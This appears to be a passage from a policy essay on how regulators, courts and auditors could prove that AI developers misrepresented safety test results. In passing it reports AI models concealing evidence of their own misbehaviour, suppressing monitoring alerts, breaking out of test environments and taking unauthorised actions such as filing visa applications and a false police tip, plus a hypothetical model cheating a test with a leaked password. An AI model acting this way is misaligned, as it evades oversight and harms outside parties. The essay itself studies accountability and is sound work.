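Even a large difference would not show intent the way Volkswagen's code did. Investigators would need other evidence that the company knew its test results were misleading when it published them.

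Even if a developer replaced an AI model within months, investigators can run a saved copy thousands of times, years later, under the original conditions, and several experts can test identical copies. This makes a saved model one of the most valuable pieces of evidence in any dispute about what the company sold or described.

### What the company knew

A prosecutor needs to show that a researcher saw the model succeed at a task and told a manager, who then signed a report saying that it had failed. She can show this without understanding why the model succeeded. Enforcers used this kind of evidence to prove knowledge at GM, Boeing and Theranos, and the evidence would be much the same at an AI company.

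Test logs can establish which version the company tested, when, and with what result. Messages show who heard about the result and how they interpreted it. Drafts of a safety report can be even more useful, because comparing them with the published version shows what the company removed, and the editing history often shows who removed it. Records of the release decision show what information managers had when they approved the model.

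Some developers' own rules create such records. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk reports explain why it is going ahead with a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board of directors and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how much the model adds to risks that exist anyway. A director who approved the report could not easily claim that nobody had told her about a danger it described.

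In large companies, scattered knowledge is a further problem. An engineer may know that a test was faulty while the executive who cites its result does not. In securities fraud cases, most courts look at the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, and are reluctant to add up what different employees knew. A message showing that the engineer's knowledge reached the executive can therefore decide a case.

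Legal privilege can also hide the best evidence. It generally protects confidential requests for legal advice, even from a subpoena, and a company's lawyers may be closely involved in deciding what a safety report will say. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as a test score. The company also loses the protection if it used its lawyers' advice to commit a fraud, though prosecutors must first give a judge some evidence of this.

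#### A wrong number and a right conclusion

A false statement in a safety report can be an honest mistake, and it can leave the conclusion unchanged. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

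METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but it agreed with Anthropic about the risk because of later evidence. A miscounted answer looks like carelessness, and METR did not accuse anyone of deception. A shareholder who sued over the error would also struggle to show it was material.

The review did put Anthropic on notice, however, and METR expected the company to revise its report. If a company repeated a figure after an outside reviewer had told it the figure was wrong, it could no longer say it didn't know. So outside reviews can supply evidence of scienter even when the reviewers find no fraud.

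### When the records are missing

No general American law requires an AI developer to keep every test log or model version. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published safety documents for five years, but not the data behind them. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test methods and results, and to give it to regulators on request.

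Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, it has a broader duty to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, which usually means switching off automatic deletion. If a company in a federal civil case carelessly loses electronic records and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. If the company meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or can decide the case against it.

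Google let its employees' chats delete themselves after 24 hours. In 2023, the judge in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google on every count.

Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The law can apply before an investigation has formally begun. The obstruction charge against Volkswagen did not depend on how its engines worked.

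These rules give a judge nothing to presume if a record never existed, either because the developer never ran a test or because its managers discussed the results only in person. Investigators would then have to rely on witnesses, or on laws that require a company to have had evidence for its claims.

AI systems create a new danger for records, because a model may tamper with them. METR says the incidents OpenAI reported to it included GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In October 2026, METR also warned that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems, because models may cover their tracks. A gap in a log might therefore come from an employee, a technical fault or the model. A court could fairly blame the company for the gap only if the company had deleted the record or failed to take reasonable care of it.

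### How much can outsiders see?

The access that investigators or auditors have determines which claims they can check.

| Access | What it can help to prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released product does | Unreleased models and the effect of safeguards |
| Internal model, through an interface | What the model can do without safeguards, and how it reasons | How the company trained it, and whether this is the version staff really use |
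| Weights and training records | Whether further training reveals more ability, and what behaviour the company rewarded | What managers understood |
| Staff interviews and decision records | Who knew about a result and who approved the claim | Whatever people forget or conceal |

Outsiders can usefully evaluate a model with very little access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But an outsider with only the public interface cannot show that a company hid an internal test result.

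In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. Only the fourth level allows auditors to rule out that the company is deceiving them about something important. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

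No auditor can currently certify that a frontier developer is being honest. Ruling out deception requires checking everything that matters, but proving a particular lie is a much smaller task, and a prosecutor may need only one test log and one email to do it.

Reviewers already see more than the public does. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

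A company's existing documents are usually stronger evidence than its written answers to questions, because staff wrote them before they knew an outsider would read them. A written answer is easier to polish, but it ties the company to a specific statement on a specific date. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its own results for GPT-5 were not misleading. If one of those answers had been false, it would have been far easier to disprove than a general promise of careful testing.

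Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A company that keeps citing an audit of an older version could mislead investors with a report that was once accurate.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted a basic limit of his company's long safety reports: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). As a remedy, he promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to immediately give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. OpenAI's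 chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei promised desks, badges and company computers, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked (Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026)). But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in negotiations. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

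Ten days later Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

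OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. But it can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

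The restriction on staff conversations matters because those conversations may be the best evidence of what the company knew. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI refused to attest to something. A formal attestation would also be a clear statement that OpenAI could later be held accountable for.

Staff may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who read about the dismissals may hesitate to answer evaluators frankly.

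The other weakness is that evaluators can depend financially on the developers they assess, as auditors did on the companies that chose and paid them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it uses access and computing credits that developers provide and needs their consent to return.

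Embedded evaluators are not part of the government, so they cannot compel anyone to answer, and lying to them is not in itself a federal crime. But if a company deceived its evaluators and then showed their favourable report to investors, the deception could become part of a fraud. Evaluators are also witnesses, and investigators could obtain notes that the evaluators were not free to publish, because a confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from a subpoena.

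### From a claim to a case

Suppose a developer tells investors during a fundraising round, "In our pre-release tests, the model could not break into a company's network without human help." An employee tells the SEC that the statement is false.

The SEC's lawyers would start with the wording of the claim, which describes only the tests the company ran before release, not everything the model can do. If an expert with better tools got the model to break into a network a year later, that would show the model was more dangerous than investors thought, but it would not make the claim false. To prove it false, the lawyers need the company's own test results.

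The logs record two rounds of tests on the version that the company released. The model failed all 40 attempts in March with ordinary tools, then succeeded in 9 of 40 in April with better tools. The SEC could ask an expert to repeat the April tests on a saved copy. The expert needn't get exactly nine successes, because a model with the same underlying ability could easily succeed anywhere from 4 to 14 times.

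The developer replies that the model cheated in seven of the nine successes by using a password that an engineer had left in the test environment by mistake. The detailed logs support this, but the two remaining successes are genuine, so "could not" is still false. If all nine had depended on the password, the company could reasonably have left them out of the count, though it might still have misled investors by not mentioning the second round.

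The lawyers then examine who knew about the test results. On 20 April a tester sent them to the head of safety. They appeared in a draft safety report from 2 May but were missing from the 9 May version. The editing history shows that the head of safety removed them an hour after a colleague wrote that they would "scare the investors". This is strong evidence of intent, and the lawyers did not need to inspect the model to find it.

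The case against the chief executive, who made the statement to investors, depends on which draft she read. If she read the first, she knew the sentence was false. If she saw only the second and had no reason to doubt it, she probably did not commit fraud. The SEC could still accuse the company of negligence under Section 17(a)(2), because a careful company would have checked the claim against its own logs. The SEC would also have to show that the April results were material, which would be easier if customers were buying the model believing it was safe to run without supervision.

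If the company deleted the April logs after the employee complained, a judge might let jurors assume the logs were unfavorable to the company. If it deleted them in May under a routine policy, before anyone expected a dispute, the SEC would have to rely on the tester's message and testimony.

The SEC's case would be weakest if the developer had stopped testing in March, because the sentence would then be accurate and there would be no hidden result to find. The SEC could argue that investors would have expected a more serious attempt, but it would need evidence that someone at the company knew the March tests were too easy.

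## Which enforcement tools could work on AI developers?

In the imaginary SEC case, a test log and an editing history were enough to prove the lie, without anyone having to explain how the model worked. Tools that produce such records should therefore be easier to use on AI developers than tools that require judging how dangerous a model is.

| Tool | Does it need insight into the model? | Does it reach models used only internally? | Does present law allow it? |
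|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports by a deadline | No | Yes | Partly; SB 53 leaves out most incidents without injuries |
| Disclosure of known differences between tests and use | No | Yes | The EU can ask for them; no express American duty |
| Unannounced tests after release | Some | No | Yes, through public access |
| Approval that can be withheld | A lot, if the agency must judge safety | Only if the law covers internal use | Not in the US; the EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal |
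| Auditors the developer neither chooses nor pays | Some | Yes | Illinois requires audits from 2028; central payment would need new rules |
| Paid whistleblowing | No | Yes | Only for securities violations and fraud on the government |
| Executive certification | No, if limited to known facts | Yes | Only for listed companies' reports to investors |
| Liability without proof of intent | Not for false statements; often for harm | Yes | Yes, for many false statements |
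| Monitors | Some | Yes | Yes, in a settlement or court order |
| Disgorgement | No | Only if someone can trace the profit | Yes |

### When does the clock start?

Investigators need only two dates to show that a report was late, but with AI it is hard to decide when the developer should have known. In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. An Anthropic agent had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Officials never processed the applications, and the tip was marked as spam. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that Anthropic seems to have found the incidents only when it reviewed old logs.

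SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a covered incident. If that rule had applied to these incidents, Anthropic could have reported the May application in October and still been on time. A developer that rarely read its logs could report later than one that checked them often. The CPSC avoids this problem by treating a manufacturer as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, and a law on AI incidents could do the same. It could also require developers to search their agents' logs within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

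The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The visa form was open to the public, so those applications would probably not have counted as incidents. A broader rule could cover any unauthorised action by a model that affects someone outside the company, with short confidential reports for minor cases.

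In response to Anthropic's disclosure, the White House told all AI companies to report incidents immediately. The Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* (TVN24) says the statement warned that the government would not tolerate late reports. The statement named no penalty or way of checking compliance.

In 2024 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make some developers report safety-test results before releasing their models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement a year later, which is a good reason to put such a duty in a statute.

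Subpoenas can give regulators some of the information they lack. In October, the FTC demanded records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the agency sent the subpoenas only after the incidents had become national news.

### Differences between the test and real use

American carmakers must list every device that weakens their emission controls, and the EPA can bring a case over an omission alone. AI developers could have a similar duty to disclose every important difference they know of between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in tests but only 91% in a sample of real conversations, so it fails more than four times as often in use (9% against 2%). The developer would have to publish both figures, even if it did not know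 why they differed.

The duty should also cover test conditions. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic evaluations in which Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, although the test machines were online. Claude models got into real systems as early as April, and Anthropic found out in late July. The duty would have required Anthropic to correct any report that relied on those tests, but only once it found out, because nobody at the company knew before then.

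A developer could avoid the duty by never comparing test results with real use. The law would therefore have to require the comparison, for example every quarter, using a random sample of real use. This would also work for internal models, since the developer keeps logs of their use. Under present American law, a developer that publishes only the 98% figure may be telling a half-truth, but one that publishes neither figure usually breaks no rule.

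Regulators could also test released models themselves, as the EPA did with cars after the Volkswagen scandal. They could use ordinary customer accounts, so the developer would not recognise them, and imitate real customers' requests, so the model would be less likely to detect a test. Some useful tests, such as checking whether a company notices harmful work split among several accounts, break developers' terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who run such tests in good faith and follow accepted practices.

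Such tests are cheap, and a regulator can repeat them whenever a developer changes its product. But they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which originated in OpenAI's internal testing.

### Approval as a reason to answer questions

Volkswagen explained its emissions when regulators threatened to withhold approval, and Cruise lost more from its suspended permits than from its fines. Withholding or suspending approval is difficult to apply to AI because there is no agreed standard for how safe a model has to be. An agency that had to certify models as safe would either approve them on weak evidence or hold them back indefinitely.

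A regulator could withhold approval of a model until the developer answered its questions. For example, it could refuse approval while the developer hadn't explained a gap in its logs, or an outside test result that contradicted its own. This requires much less insight into the model than judging that it is safe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Critics say licensing favours large companies, which can more easily handle the paperwork and delay. Licensing only the most capable models would reduce this problem, but developers that already had a licence would keep an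 advantage.

A more serious problem is that approval for release does not cover internal use. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A developer that was denied permission to sell a model could still use it for a great deal of internal work. Approval would have to begin before large-scale internal use, when the regulator has no outside measurements to compare with the developer's account.

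### Who should pay the auditor?

The experiment in Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the firm being audited assigns them, pays them and checks their work. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers for AI audits, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

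A levy could be small. Charging 0.1% of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would raise about $33 million. That is more than four times the $7.5 million with which Miles Brundage started AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Finding the auditors would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. A law that demanded thorough audits of every developer at once would probably lead to many poor audits, so it would make sense to begin with the few largest companies. Brundage and colleagues also want a supervisory body for the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron.

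The Decoder suggests that insurers and business customers could push developers towards audits even without a law. Business customers have some influence, since more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). But customers will ask mainly about dangers to themselves. For example, a bank may insist on knowing whether a model leaks its data but never ask how the developer tests unreleased models on the open internet.

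A corporate monitor has more authority than an auditor because a court or prosecutor backs the appointment. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do similar work, but the developers admitted them voluntarily and could decline to renew the arrangement. A settlement of California's lawsuit could make such access compulsory for several years. However, monitors are appointed only after a company is in legal trouble, so they are poor at detecting a developer's first misrepresentation.

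### Rewards for insiders

Employees can report lies about internal models that no outsider will test, and evidence from healthcare fraud suggests that people are more likely to come forward when they are paid for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, defined whistleblower protection as a ban on retaliation and deliberately did not address enforcement mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues also include whistleblower bounties among their safeguards against companies that hide information from auditors.

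Whistleblower rewards usually come out of the penalty, so small penalties lead to small rewards. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000. If California copied the SEC's programme exactly, it would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC gives awards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

Staff at a developer also have far more to lose than most whistleblowers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, although non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. An employee who exposes a serious lie during that time could lose much of her savings. A state could set a minimum reward for whistleblowers and pay it from a levy on developers.

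Companies object that whistleblower rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government with problems that managers could have fixed quickly. The SEC's rules partly address this. If an employee reports internally first and then tells the agency within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the date of her internal report.

### What could an executive honestly sign?

Because Anthropic is now listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its quarterly and annual reports. They have to state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false or misleading statements, including any about safety. OpenAI's executives have no such duty while the company remains private. The certification covers only what matters to investors, so it may leave out a danger that falls mostly on other people.

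Holding managers personally responsible is particularly useful at a company where shareholders cannot remove them. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal.

An executive could certify a frontier model's testing process and known results. Certifying that the model is safe would mean guessing or lying, because nobody knows whether it is. A certificate might say that the company ran the listed tests on the version it released, that the report includes every serious adverse result, and that the executive knows of no internal finding that contradicts it. A court could check each of these statements. Managers below her would probably have to sign similar statements first, which would show how far up the company a bad result had been reported.

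Outsiders can check promises about process without internal records. In September 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments of risks such as loss of control but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI may dispute what it had promised, but anyone can check whether it published the assessments.

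The chief executive should sign the certificate, because if only the head of safety signed it, the company would have someone convenient to blame, as Boeing did with two low-level employees.

### How large would the fines have to be?

Suppose a developer hides a bad test result, releases its model early and makes an extra $200 million in profit. That figure is plausible, given that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. To deter the lie, the maximum fine multiplied by the chance of punishment has to exceed $200 million.

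The EU AI Act's 3% ceiling applies to the previous financial year's revenue. This makes a large difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If its fourth quarter matched its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion. For OpenAI, the table uses four times the $10 billion third-quarter revenue reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

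| Fine | Maximum | Chance of punishment needed | Chance needed if the developer also gives up the $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter | 99.5% |
| EU, on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | Cannot deter | 59% |
| EU, on OpenAI's third-quarter rate | $1.2 billion | 17% | 14% |
| EU, on Anthropic's estimated 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 13% | 12% |

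SB 53's fine of $1 million per violation is so small that the lie would be profitable even if punishment were certain. To make it unprofitable, California would have to count more than 200 violations, or more than 600 if it caught only one such lie in three. At that detection rate, a single fine deters only lies worth less than about $333,000. Anthropic took in that much about every two and a half minutes.

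The EU's maximum fine looks adequate for 2027, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Volkswagen's American civil settlement came to less than a tenth of the maximum for each car. A tenth of the EU's $1.5 billion maximum would be $150 million, again less than the gain.

A lie that keeps the share price high can be worth far more. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so a lie that kept the price 1% higher would be worth $11 billion to its shareholders. Every fine in the table is far smaller. If the truth came out, a fall in the share price would be much of the punishment, but probably only if the hidden danger threatened customers or investors.

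Disgorgement alone leaves a company caught lying no worse off than an honest one, so it deters lying only when combined with a fine. It adds the most deterrence when the fine is small. In the table, disgorgement takes the EU's fine, based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, from useless to moderately effective.

Profits from misconduct are hard to calculate. Since *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the SEC has generally been able to take only net profits, after legitimate expenses. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and could argue that computing costs had consumed any gain. But developers can sometimes link revenue to particular conduct. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint. An internal model that speeds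 up research may produce no revenue to trace.

### Does liability punish openness?

California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own publications. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A rival that had never looked for these problems would have had no such findings for the attorney general to quote. Brinsa expects the FTC to use voluntary safety statements as evidence too, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

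This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary disclosure, because a developer that publishes less would face fewer lawsuits. The best response is to require the same disclosures from every developer. Staying silent would then be a violation, and the frankest company would no longer stand out. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company will keep its embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does, so competition may limit other voluntary measures too.

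The law could also protect reports made in good faith. American pilots who unintentionally break a flying rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or accidents. A developer that reported an escaped agent on time could avoid a fine for the escape, but it would still be liable for any lies it told and have to compensate the victims. Without those exceptions, a company could knowingly take risks and avoid liability by reporting the results afterwards.

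Much of the law that California and the FTC use already doesn't require proof of intent. Liability without that proof need not discourage honest estimates if the law includes an exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. Such an exception also rightly focuses enforcement on whether the company had evidence for what it said.

### Paying for the harm instead

Some critics would rather make developers pay for the damage their models do than police what developers say about those models. Kahn reports growing support for holding developers strictly liable, as a tiger's owner is for injuries the animal causes. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land.

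Strict liability avoids the openness problem almost entirely, because a secretive developer would owe as much as a frank one for the same harm. But the victim still has to prove that a particular model caused the harm, and may need the developer's logs to do so. Kahn also warns that it could discourage open-source models, whose developers cannot control what others do with them. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a hospital's misuse of its model may prefer to run the medical service itself.

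A developer also can't compensate victims once it runs out of money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a catastrophe too large to compensate. If an escaped AI agent does $2 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $100 million. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Under his proposal, developers would pay heavily for near misses, but a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute.

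Insurers could help by charging careless developers more, if they can tell which ones are careless. They would depend on the same test results and incident records as a regulator. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole industry can pay, so compulsory insurance would work better for ordinary accidents than for the worst ones. Rules against misrepresentation would still be necessary alongside insurance or strict liability, because an insurer that believes a false safety report will charge the wrong price.

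### Who would enforce the rules?

Few agencies employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest government teams, had just over 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues counted. Agencies therefore have good reason to begin with cases about late reports, missing documents and altered records, which ordinary investigators already know how to handle. If a case depends on evaluating the model, an agency can hire outside experts, as the European Commission may under the AI Act.

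Governments may also hesitate to punish companies they depend on. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all the venture capital in the country. Half of California's total was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, which suggests that dependence does not always prevent enforcement. Having several enforcers also helps, because Florida and the European Commission depend much less on these companies.

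A single federal law could give up that advantage. OpenAI published a blueprint for one in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes it as "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The blueprint appeared in the same week as the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). Copying the state laws would extend them nationwide, including their small fines and narrow definition of an incident. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026), Brundage discusses the weaknesses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act and argues for auditing whole companies instead of individual models.

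The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for stricter rules on 30 November, citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Their support makes a law more likely, but it also gives them influence over the definitions and exceptions that determine who is fined. Congress could make favouritism harder by fixing some penalties in advance, such as a share of revenue for each day a report is late. An official who wanted to be lenient with an important company would then have to do so openly.
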